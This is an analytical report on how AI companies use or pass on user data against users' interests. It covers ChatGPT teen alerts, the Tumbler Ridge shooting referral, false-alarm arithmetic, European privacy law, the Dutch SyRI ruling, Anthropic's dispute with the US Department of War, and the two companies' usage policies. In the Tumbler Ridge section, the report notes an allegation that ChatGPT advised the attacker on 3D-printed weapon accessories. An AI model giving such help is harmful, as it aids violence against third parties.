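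The alerts reach only some families. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* notes that teenagers without a linked parent get the restricted version but no parental notifications. Its *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues from experience with social media that most families do not understand or use parental controls. The organisation tested both linked and unlinked accounts in the summer of 2026 and rated the product an "unacceptable risk" after failures in five areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a failure of the alerts themselves.

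In September 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it would be "very reasonable" for the company to contact the authorities about a suicidal minor if it could not reach the parents, according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*.

### Tumbler Ridge

According to DW, on 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

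OpenAI's software had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and the company banned it after human reviewers read the conversations. *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm that has represented a family suing OpenAI, is more critical. It says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to call the police, but the company's leaders refused. OpenAI also argued that too many referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced.

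O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning". The company had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have referred the account. Some of these changes seem to predate the shooting, since O'Leary dates the work with experts to "several months ago".

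O’Leary also disclosed that the attacker had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name. The company promised to get better at recognising banned users who return, and to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police. Altman later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient", and in September the province announced a lawsuit in California over the failure to notify the police (Rossland Telegraph, *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI*, 2026). A media report in November alleged that ChatGPT had also advised the attacker on 3D-printed weapon accessories, which would mean that the failures went beyond the referral (Joveski, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, 2026).

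A police visit in June might have saved eight people and perhaps the attacker. It might also have achieved nothing, since the police would have needed grounds to act eight months before any crime. The case for a lower threshold also depends on how many other people wrote similar things and hurt nobody, and OpenAI has not published that number.

OpenAI's referral of a user to the FBI seems to have worked in Florida. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a 25-year-old man who told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted her hobbies and the places she went, and planned to wait for her in a car park. After the referral, the police arrested him. He lost his job, pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said he owned no guns. The referral went against the user's interests to protect someone else, and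 a duty of loyalty owed only to users would have made it harder.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) objects in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of the year but omits the referrals OpenAI made on its own initiative. The company has promised a fuller report in early 2027. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) describes two referrals Anthropic made within six weeks and says the company has published no threshold for making them.

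### The arithmetic of false alarms

Three numbers determine how often an alert is right. **Sensitivity** is the share of people at risk whom the detector flags. **Specificity** is the share of everyone else whom it leaves alone. **Prevalence** is the share of people who are at risk in the first place. Then:

Share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

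If a system has a million weekly users and the prevalence is OpenAI's figure of 0.15 per cent, 1,500 users are at risk and 998,500 are not. The detectors below are hypothetical.

| Sensitivity and specificity | At risk and flagged | At risk and missed | Flagged by mistake | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 99% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 90% and 99.9% | 1,350 | 150 | 999 | 57% |
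| 50% and 99.99% | 750 | 750 | 100 | 88% |

Seven out of eight of the first detector's alerts are wrong, even though it sounds excellent. The third detector's alerts are usually right, but it misses half the people it is meant to find. A company can normally reduce false alarms by raising the score needed to trigger an alert, but the same detector will then miss more people.

Human review helps. If reviewers dismissed 90 per cent of the first detector's false alarms and kept 90 per cent of its correct alerts, 55 per cent of the remaining alerts would be right. But with 800 million users, reviewers would have to read about 9 million conversations every week. At five minutes each, that would take almost 19,000 people working full time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up.

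The rarer an event is, the more false alerts a detector produces for each correct one. Altman has guessed that as many as 1,500 people a week may talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then die by it. A detector with 90 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity would flag 1,350 of them and about 8 million other people, or roughly 5,900 false alerts for each correct one. Many of those other people would be in real distress and might welcome some support, but few would need a police visit. An equally accurate detector for mass shootings would have an even worse ratio, because they are rarer still.

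### When help does more harm than good

The first detector makes 7.4 false alerts for every correct one, so it helps the people it flags, on balance, only if a correct alert does more than 7.4 times as much good as a false one does harm. A helpline number on the screen can easily meet this condition, because it might help one person a great deal, while the seven or so flagged by mistake lose a few seconds and are perhaps annoyed. Police visits are much less likely to meet it, because a false alert can lead to someone spending a night in hospital or losing a job. In the United States, it can occasionally lead to the person's death. According to the *Washington Post*'s database, about a fifth of the people American police have shot dead since 2015 showed signs of mental illness.

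Even a correct alert may not help. Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy studied involuntary hospitalisation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where chance largely determined which doctor assessed each patient and some doctors were more likely to admit than others. Among patients whom some doctors would have admitted and others would not, admission nearly doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose over the next three months. The result, published in 2025, applies to borderline cases like those a sensitive detector adds, but not to patients whom every doctor would have admitted.

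Gentler contact can help people who have refused treatment. Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom reported in 2001 on 843 patients who had been hospitalized for depression or a suicidal crisis and had declined or dropped out of further care. Half of them, chosen at random, received short, friendly letters for five years that asked nothing of them. Fewer patients in this group died by suicide in the first two years than in the other half. Later trials of similar messages have had mixed results. The patients had not agreed to receive the letters, but they could throw them away.

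The software can also harm people it never flags. If a fifth of the 1,500 people at risk heard that ChatGPT calls the police and stopped mentioning suicide, the first detector would find 1,080 people instead of 1,350, and 300 would lose a place where they could talk. Nobody has measured how many people would stop, but the Samaritans' critics said some did. The anger that Al-Sibai reported when OpenAI disclosed its scanning for threats to others also suggests the worry is realistic.

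### Who receives the result

One way to tell protection from surveillance is to look at who receives the result. If only the person sees it, as with the mood diary, she decides what happens next, much as she would after Mill's warning at the risky bridge. But a result can go only to her and still mainly serve someone else. A chatbot might show a helpline number and end the conversation because its maker fears a lawsuit. A woman who had already rung the helpline would then lose the chatbot she was talking to.

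A warning may also not be enough. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT recommended the American crisis line 988 to Sophie Rottenberg, who later died, and that it is unclear whether she contacted the line. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher quoted there, thinks that people who intend to die need a human who is trained to assess the risk and can get them into care.

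When an alert goes to a relative, it matters a great deal whether the user chose that person. Users pick their trusted contacts, but usually not the parent who gets an alert. Most parents would help, but a 16-year-old may be suicidal because of what happens at home, or because she is gay and her father has said what he would do if a child of his were. The alert would leave out her messages, but he would probably ask her about it. The software cannot easily determine which kind of parent it is alerting, though she can sometimes provide that information if the software is designed to take it into account.

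Sending the result to a clinician seems the safest choice because clinicians have training and a duty of confidentiality, but it can also end in coercion, since doctors in many countries can start the process of detaining a patient. None of OpenAI's announced alerts goes directly to a clinician, and the helplines depend on the user making contact. OpenAI tells users they do not have to give a crisis line their name, but confidentiality may have exceptions if they are in immediate danger. Even then, the listener will try to work with them before involving the emergency services.

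The police can act without anyone's agreement, so a mistake in involving them does the most harm, but for the same reason they are sometimes the only people who can help. If a woman tells a chatbot that she has taken an overdose, gives her address and stops replying, sending officers to break down her door plainly serves her interests. She cannot consent, and a letter would arrive too late. If she wrote only that she could not face another Monday, sending them would probably go against her interests.

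How sure a company should be before it acts on an alert depends on who will be told, although the recipient does not settle whether a use is for the person. A company can show the person a helpline number even if only one alert in eight is right. Its alerts should be far more reliable before it writes to the person's father, and more reliable still before it calls the police, unless the person could die while it waits.

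## State and public-interest uses against a person

Police officers who break down a woman's door because data shows she has taken an overdose are using that data in her interest. Most police work uses data against someone, and few people think that is wrong in itself. If it were always unacceptable to use data against the person it describes, a detective could not trace a burglar's phone, a tax office could not compare a landlord's return with his bank records, a bank could not act on fraud it found when screening payments, and a journalist could not search company registers for a minister's hidden shares.

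Most people accept tax audits and murder inquiries, even though both can work against the interests of innocent people. A tax inspector may take up two weekends of an honest shopkeeper's time with paperwork and find nothing. A detective who checks which phones were near a murder learns where a dozen uninvolved people spent the night. These people did nothing to forfeit their interests, so the beneficiary test cannot be saved just by ignoring interests that nobody is entitled to, such as a burglar's interest in keeping what he stole.

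A defender of the test could instead judge these practices by their expected effects, before anyone knows who will be burgled or audited. Nearly everyone can then expect to gain from living somewhere with detectives and tax inspectors. This is a good argument for having them, but it doesn't clearly limit what they may look at, and it would support opening everyone's post if that prevented enough crime. The residents of a district that inspectors always search first could also object in advance, like the lender's applicants who had missed payments.

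Journalism needs a separate argument, because no legislature decides whom a reporter may investigate, and her target may have broken no law. The European Court of Human Rights weighs the target's privacy against freedom of expression, considering, among other things, whether the story contributes to a debate of general interest and whether the target is a public figure. A story about a minister's shares would easily pass this test, but a reporter who used the same skills to reveal that his teenage daughter was in therapy would probably lose her case.

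A use that works against the data subject can therefore be acceptable, but whoever wants to do it needs a justification that includes limits.

### What human rights law requires instead of benefit

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with this right only if the interference has a basis in law, pursues one of several listed aims and is "necessary in a democratic society". Article 13 adds a right to an effective remedy. Neither article requires the interference to benefit the person affected.

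Suppose a council suspects that a man is claiming housing benefit as a single person while living with his partner, and it wants to see his electricity readings. It needs a law that authorises the check, and that law must be public and precise enough for people to foresee when officials may use it. The GDPR similarly bars public authorities from relying on "legitimate interests" when they carry out their official tasks.

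The council will have little trouble naming a legitimate aim, because the list includes national security, public safety, preventing crime, the country's economic well-being and the rights of others. These cover almost any aim a government would state publicly.

Necessity and proportionality matter more. The European Court asks whether the measure answers a "pressing social need" and whether the intrusion is proportionate to the aim. If the council could settle the matter by asking the man for his tenancy agreement, it has a weak case for reading his meter. A month of meter readings might be proportionate to a suspected fraud of €6,000, but reading two years of his private messages would not be.

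Finally, the man needs somewhere to seek redress, such as a court or an independent body that can stop the check and correct a mistake. The authorities may keep an investigation secret while it is under way, but someone independent must then supervise it, because he cannot complain about something he does not know is happening.

The Court applied these conditions to face recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester. The police found pictures of this online, used face recognition to identify and locate him, and arrested him. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration. The European Court found a violation because he had been peaceful and the offence was minor. Police use of the same software to find a murderer could meet the conditions, even though the murderer would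 lose far more than Glukhin did.

### The Dutch SyRI judgment

The Dutch government used a legal instrument called SyRI, or *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes, according to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). A municipality and bodies such as the tax authority could ask for a SyRI project in a particular area. The law let them combine many categories of data, including income, debts, housing, education and benefits. A separate body replaced names with codes, linked the files and compared them with a risk model. It then restored the names of people who matched the model, and government analysts examined those cases. The result was a "risk report", which meant that someone deserved investigation but did not by itself stop their benefits.

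OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* describes nearly ten years of pilot projects with no specific legal basis. Parliament then passed a law for the system in 2014 without meaningful debate, despite harsh criticism from the data protection authority. Several legislators had trouble remembering their involvement when a newspaper later asked them about it.

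A group of civil society organisations, a trade union and two authors sued the state. The court agreed with the government that fighting fraud was a pressing social need. It also held that a risk report significantly affects the person it names, even if an investigation finds nothing. The court then considered whether the law struck a fair balance between catching fraud and protecting private life. ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands* reports that the court found the government's interests too weak to justify the intrusion.

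Secrecy was the largest problem with SyRI. IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* explains that neither the risk model nor its indicators were public. The court saw no sign that SyRI used deep learning, but the law would have allowed it. The court also thought the system collected too much data for purposes the law did not define specifically enough.

The government kept the indicators secret because people who know them can try to avoid them. But suppose the model flags a nurse because her flat uses very little water, when she simply works nights and showers at the hospital. She could clear this up in one phone call, but she doesn't know about the indicator, and the state has no duty to tell her that it has flagged her. A judge also couldn't check whether the model treated poor or immigrant residents unfairly, which was a serious worry because the government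 had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods.

On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI law violated Article 8. Privacy First, a campaign group and one of the claimants, points out that the judgment is final because the government did not appeal. Several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using the system in 2019.

A government could meet many of the judges' objections to SyRI by publishing the indicators, having an independent body approve each project and informing the people it flags. The judges did not object that the system worked against those people, and they did not rule that a state may never link its files to find fraud. A government could also try again with a different law. The Dutch government later proposed legislation that *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Fahy and van Hoboken, 2021) describes as arguably more invasive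 than SyRI.

### One suspect or everyone

Privacy First stresses that the court found SyRI intruded disproportionately on everyone whose data it analysed, not only on those it marked as high risk. If a project analyses 10,000 households and finds 50 frauds, officials have examined the data of 9,950 households that did nothing wrong. **Mass surveillance** means collecting or analysing information about all or much of a population without a reason to suspect the individuals in it.

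Suppose a law allows two kinds of search. With a judge's permission, a detective may read the messages of a man she suspects of robbing a pharmacy. A police department may also have a language model read the messages of all one million people in the city and list anything that looks like an offence. The detective is trying to solve a known crime, but the department is searching everyone's messages for any crime they may have committed. Most adults have at some point paid a cleaner in cash or told an insurer something untrue, so the department would soon have a possible offence listed for almost everyone. An official who disliked a campaigner could then look her up and choose an offence to pursue her for.

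Much of this surveillance used to be too expensive. If an analyst needs 20 hours to read a year of one person's messages, reading a million people's would keep about 11,000 analysts busy for a year. The police therefore had to choose whose messages to read, regardless of what the law allowed. At the price Lermen and colleagues paid per attempt, a government could try to unmask a million pseudonymous accounts for at most $4 million, so the people behind those accounts have lost a protection without any legislature voting to remove it.

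Many lawful steps can also add up to something the law would not allow in one step. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the police obtained 127 days of a man's phone location records from his phone company without a warrant. Each record showed only roughly where the phone was at one moment, but together they showed how he lived. The Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant for such records. However, American agencies have bought similar records from data brokers without a warrant, on the view that the ruling does not cover purchases.

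Supervision also gets harder, because a judge can read one application and question the detective, but nobody can do that for a million people. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* accepts that traditional oversight becomes nearly impossible when small teams must review systems that work at machine speed. It proposes giving the overseers AI as well. That might help them find violations, but they would then depend on one model to check another.

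People accept some searches that cover everyone, so scale alone does not determine whether a search is acceptable. Tax offices in many countries compare every employee's return with what the employer reported. The check is limited to one narrow question, people know about it, and anyone who gets a letter can see which figure is in dispute. It may even be fairer than relying on an inspector's hunches. The model that reads a city's messages has none of these advantages, and SyRI had few of them.

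In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk to protect national security, but only with safeguards at every stage, including independent approval before the interception starts. The court ruled against the British system partly because a minister had approved the warrants.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

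In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought over whether "lawful" was a sufficient limit on surveillance. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The contract rules for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or directly see how the department used Claude.

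In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. On weapons, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

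If the department lawfully bought location data on a million Americans from brokers and asked Claude to find everyone who attended certain meetings, an "all lawful uses" contract would allow it, but Anthropic's limit would not. Under such a contract, the supplier has no ground to object unless a law forbids the use, whereas Article 8 requires a law that authorises the intrusion.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label the company a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March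 an under-secretary was still emailing Amodei about contract language and wrote that they were "very close here".

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had acted under two different statutes. In late March, the California court blocked the measures before it. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the other statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed one company's financial losses against court interference in military procurement during a war.

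The final rulings also reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had not given the company a proper chance to respond first. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the statute before her, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The department could still buy from other suppliers.

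On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's views on regulating AI. The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

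Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic had defeated the wider boycott in California, but the designation that keeps Claude out of military systems still stood. Neither court had ruled on whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

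The best argument for the department is that decisions about lawful operations should rest with an elected president, because voters cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, objects to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". However, a refusal to sell is a veto only if the buyer cannot buy elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. The argument would be much stronger if one company had the only capable model.

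### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the contract, which allows "all lawful purposes" but rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. OpenAI says the department regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. On 2 March the parties added a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement.

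The addition directly addresses purchased location data, but it covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. If analysts used the system on foreign networks and it collected many Americans' messages, the department could say this was unintentional. Anthropic had raised the same worry about unintended collection.

OpenAI's agreement is probably easier to enforce than Anthropic's was. OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safety software, and its security-cleared staff work alongside the government, so it has some chance of noticing a breach. It can also end the contract. The contract refers to surveillance laws as they stood when it was signed, and OpenAI says this will keep the limits in place if Congress or the department later weakens the rules.

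Both companies limited their protections to Americans. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in *In Claude We Trust?*, doubts that this is enough, because human rights standards also cover surveillance of people abroad, who have as much to lose as Americans do when a stranger reads their messages. Shany also considers contracts a weak guarantee, since outsiders can hardly check what a state does in the name of national security. He would rather build human rights protections into the model.

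### Government exceptions in company rules

These contracts are examples of a wider practice. Both companies publish rules for everyone and reserve the right to agree different ones with governments.

OpenAI's usage policies forbid national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses without the company's review and approval. A clause headed "OpenAI-approved use" lets the company grant particular partners exceptions to some of its other rules if the use is "beneficial to society" and has suitable safeguards. The factors it lists for this decision include who the partner is, what the partner wants to do, the safeguards and the partner's promises to comply, but not the people in the data.

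In its Principles for National Security Partnerships, published in July 2026, OpenAI supports government uses of AI that benefit people, strengthen democracy and keep humans responsible for serious decisions. It accepts that protecting the public can involve force and intrusions on privacy, and it leaves decisions about both to accountable governments that respect the rule of law.

The Principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, but they describe it as "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring. That wording would not cover a police scan of everyone's messages if a legislature authorised it and set a few conditions. Under another part of the definition, OpenAI will not support domestic uses that infer sensitive traits about identifiable people and use those traits to disadvantage them. This rules out a use because it works against the person, but only if it involves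 a sensitive trait.

Anthropic's clause is shorter and remains in the usage policy that took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic may agree with a government customer on restrictions that fit its "public mission and legal authorities" if Anthropic judges that those restrictions and the safeguards adequately reduce the harms the policy is meant to prevent. Those harms include covert tracking, so the data subject's interests still count, but only as a risk for Anthropic to weigh.

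The companies' texts match the conditions in human rights law only in part:

| Condition | OpenAI's Principles | Anthropic's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No "unauthorized" domestic surveillance and no evasion of legal duties | Restrictions fit the customer's legal authorities |
| Legitimate aim | The use should benefit people | Restrictions fit the customer's public mission |
| Necessity | No duty to choose the least intrusive method | No duty to choose the least intrusive method |
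| Proportionality | No "unconstrained" monitoring; accountable governments make the trade-offs | Anthropic judges whether the safeguards are adequate |
| Redress | Oversight by public bodies, but no route for the person affected | None mentioned |

Under Anthropic's ordinary rules, a welfare office probably could not run a system like SyRI on Claude, because the policy's allowance for fraud detection covers analysis that people have agreed to. A tailored contract could permit it. SyRI might also satisfy much of OpenAI's Principles, since Parliament had authorised it, it served a public purpose and officials decided whom to investigate. Yet a court in The Hague ruled against it because residents could not find out how it judged them or defend themselves.

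Both companies rely mainly on the customer's legal authority, a public benefit and their own judgement, rather than on the data subject's interests. This is reasonable where courts and parliaments already protect the person, since a company is badly placed to second-guess them. It is much less reassuring where the law has not caught up with AI, as Anthropic complained about surveillance. OpenAI says it will help to identify such gaps and that some laws may have to change before it supplies a system.

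OpenAI compares its future decisions to "case law", but it promises to share them only within the company. A resident whose government used an approved system against her could read the general principles without learning that an exception existed. OpenAI could publish its reasons with the operational details removed, as courts sometimes do in national security cases.

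## How OpenAI and Anthropic combine the tests

OpenAI and Anthropic customers without a tailored contract must follow the companies' published usage policies, which determine whether a shop, an employer or a former spouse may use a model to process someone else's data. Neither company applies a single test. OpenAI allows some uses only if the data subject consents, bans others even with consent, and makes an exception to one ban for medical and safety reasons. Anthropic also combines consent, bans and exceptions, but its limits often differ, so one company may allow an app that the other forbids.

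### The privacy rules, sorted by test

The table covers OpenAI's policies in force since 20 November 2026 and Anthropic's policy in force since 12 November. "Ban" means the clause itself makes no exception for consent or for a benefit to the person.

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting or sharing private information | Consent | Consent, plus whatever privacy law requires |
| Selling profiles compiled from several sources | Consent | Consent and harm: forbidden if people have not agreed and the profile serves another prohibited use |
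| Building a face recognition database | Consent | Consent |
| Identifying people in public places in real time | Ban | Consent |
| Tracking someone's movements, messages or contacts | Consent | Consent |
| Unmasking an anonymous account | Consent | Harm: forbidden if the aim is to harass, intimidate, surveil or hurt the person |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour | Ban | Consent, or perhaps only notice |
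| Inferring traits such as religion from biometric data | Ban | Ban |
| Inferring emotions | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Ban everywhere, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Imitating someone's face or voice | Consent and harm: forbidden without consent if people could take it for real | Harm: forbidden if it misleads people |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | Ban, if based solely on traits or profiling | Ban on suggesting any law enforcement decision |
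| Deciding about someone's job, home, credit or benefits | Harm: a human must review it | Harm: a human must review it, except for some decisions in the person's favour |

Both policies rely mainly on consent. They use the beneficiary test mostly in exceptions, and they hardly use purpose limitation. Neither company asks why a customer first collected the data, though Anthropic forbids breaches of privacy law, which for customers in Europe includes the GDPR's purpose rule.

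### OpenAI's bans and the problem with "profiling"

OpenAI's list looks much like Article 5 of the AI Act, but some conditions differ. The Act bans scraped face recognition databases even if the people in them consent, while OpenAI forbids them only "without data subject consent". Under OpenAI's rule, a marathon organiser could use one to find runners' photos if every runner agreed. A database of a million strangers would still be forbidden in practice, because nobody could ask them all.

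OpenAI's rule on social scoring is stricter than the Act's. The Act's ban depends on how someone treats people because of their scores. OpenAI bans classifying people at all based on their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, including "social scoring, profiling, or inferring sensitive attributes". Read literally, this would stop a dating app from sorting its members into introverts and extroverts, even if they had all signed up for that.

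The clause also conflicts with the sentence that introduces the privacy rules. In that sentence, OpenAI forbids customers to profile people's private information "without their authorization", which implies that customers may do so if those people authorise it. A few lines later, OpenAI lists profiling among the things customers may never do. The woman with the mood diary has authorised her assistant to infer from her voice whether she is depressed, which seems to satisfy the introductory sentence but break the rule in the list.

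One could reconcile them by reading the whole list, like its opening sentence, as being about the privacy "of others". This works if she pastes her own notes into ChatGPT, but less well for a company that sells the diary, because to the company she is one of those others. OpenAI presumably does not want to ban mood diaries, but a cautious developer could not tell that from the wording. The policies bind only customers, so they do not prevent OpenAI from estimating its own users' ages from their behaviour.

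OpenAI's rule on emotions is clearer than the AI Act's and protects the call handler better. The Act may let an employer score the transcript of a call, but OpenAI's clause covers any inference about emotions in the workplace, so it seems to include transcripts. The clause makes an exception for inferences "necessary for medical or safety reasons", which OpenAI does not define, so an employer outside Europe could argue that spotting burnout is medical. The Commission's guidelines reject that argument in the EU, where an employer that relied on it could satisfy OpenAI's rule and still break the law.

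OpenAI forbids imitating a person's likeness only if the person has not consented and the result could confuse people about whether it is real. This rule allows a clearly labelled video of a minister singing badly, even if he objects. The confusion condition protects the audience at least as much as the person in the video. A label would hardly reduce the harm of intimate images, and OpenAI has a separate rule for them that depends only on consent.

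OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists changes on model training, children, high-stakes uses and national security. It lists no changes to the privacy clauses, so the contradiction about profiling probably predates the new version.

### What counts as agreement for Anthropic

Anthropic revised its surveillance rules partly in response to misuse it had seen over the past year, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). The main clause forbids customers to "target or track" a person without consent by monitoring, for example, their location, online activities or communications. It also covers the analysis of data collected earlier, so a man would break it by giving Claude his former partner's old messages and asking where she spends her evenings.

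She might break the rule too, because if she asks Claude to list the threats in his messages, she is analysing his communications without his consent. She can answer that reading messages someone sent her is not tracking him, and Anthropic would surely accept this. But her answer depends on what "track" means, since neither of them has consented to more than the other.

Another clause separates the two requests by their aim. It forbids compiling a dossier on someone, or unmasking or locating a person from anonymous activity, "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". This is the closest either company comes to a general rule against using data against a person. The clause would probably let the historians identify informers in the police archive, since they are not trying to hurt anyone. It also has the usual weakness of the aim reading, because someone who unmasks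 an anonymous blogger in the sincere belief that she needs help does not break it, even if she loses her job as a result.

A data broker breaks Anthropic's rule on profiles only if it compiles them for others without people's "awareness and agreement" and does so to further another prohibited use. A broker that used Claude to compile a list of likely new parents without their agreement and sold it to a pram shop might not break the rule, because the list would not further another prohibited use. The broker could still break the general clause against violating privacy law, but how much that clause protects the parents depends on where they live.

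Anthropic's policy prohibits scoring people's trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent". If notice is enough, a letting agency could score its applicants after adding one line to the application form. If the agency also needs consent, it has to give applicants a real chance to refuse. OpenAI would not allow the score in either case.

The section ends with a general allowance for "analysis or tracking that individuals have agreed to", including consumer apps that a user has opted into. This permits the mood diary, which Anthropic's ban on emotion recognition might otherwise cover if nobody regarded it as medical. But the allowance does not require the agreement to be freely given. If the call handler's employment contract said that she agrees to emotion scoring, European law would usually treat her consent as invalid. Under Anthropic's wording, the employer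 could argue that her signature lifts the ban. The same argument would apply to the ban on inferring someone's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data. It would be better to read the allowance as applying only to clauses that mention consent, but the policy does not state that limit.

Anthropic's own examples make it harder to insist on free agreement. They include checks for fraud and money laundering on a financial account, and a customer who objects to money laundering checks will not find a bank without them. Banks run these checks because the law requires them and because crime hurts other people, which is a good justification but one that comes from the harm test.

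The policy also allows journalism, security research and content moderation "provided these activities are not used for the purposes prohibited above". A reporter who traces a minister's hidden shareholdings through company registers has not asked for his consent, so a strict reader could say the proviso excludes her work. It makes more sense to read "purposes" as what the reporter wants to achieve, which is to publish a story, not to monitor the minister.

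Anthropic has separate guidance for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by browsing websites. Its *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, in a version older than the November policy, forbids using agents to profile people based on their sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances, or to use face recognition software or websites. It makes no exception for consent, whereas the main policy forbids face recognition only without the person's consent. Under the agent guidance, a woman who suspects that someone has put her photos on fake dating profiles could not send an agent to search for her own face, even though the search is plainly for her. The extra caution is understandable, because an agent can run such searches thousands of times and cannot easily check that the face in a photo belongs to the person asking.

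In *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, Cornelißen (2026) notes that headlines mostly covered Anthropic's new rule against abusing its models, but thinks the rewritten sections on surveillance and high-risk uses matter more to companies that build products. Cornelißen argues that a customer or legal department can hold a company to whatever the text now says explicitly, even though Anthropic describes most of its changes as clarifications.

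### When a decision is wholly in the person's favour

Anthropic applies the beneficiary test most clearly in its rules on high-risk decisions. If Claude recommends a decision about someone's job, loan, home, insurance or benefits, a qualified person must review the recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. These rules would apply to an employer that used Claude to grade the call handler's transcripts for accuracy. OpenAI also requires human review of high-stakes decisions, but its policies do not generally require telling the person affected that AI was involved.

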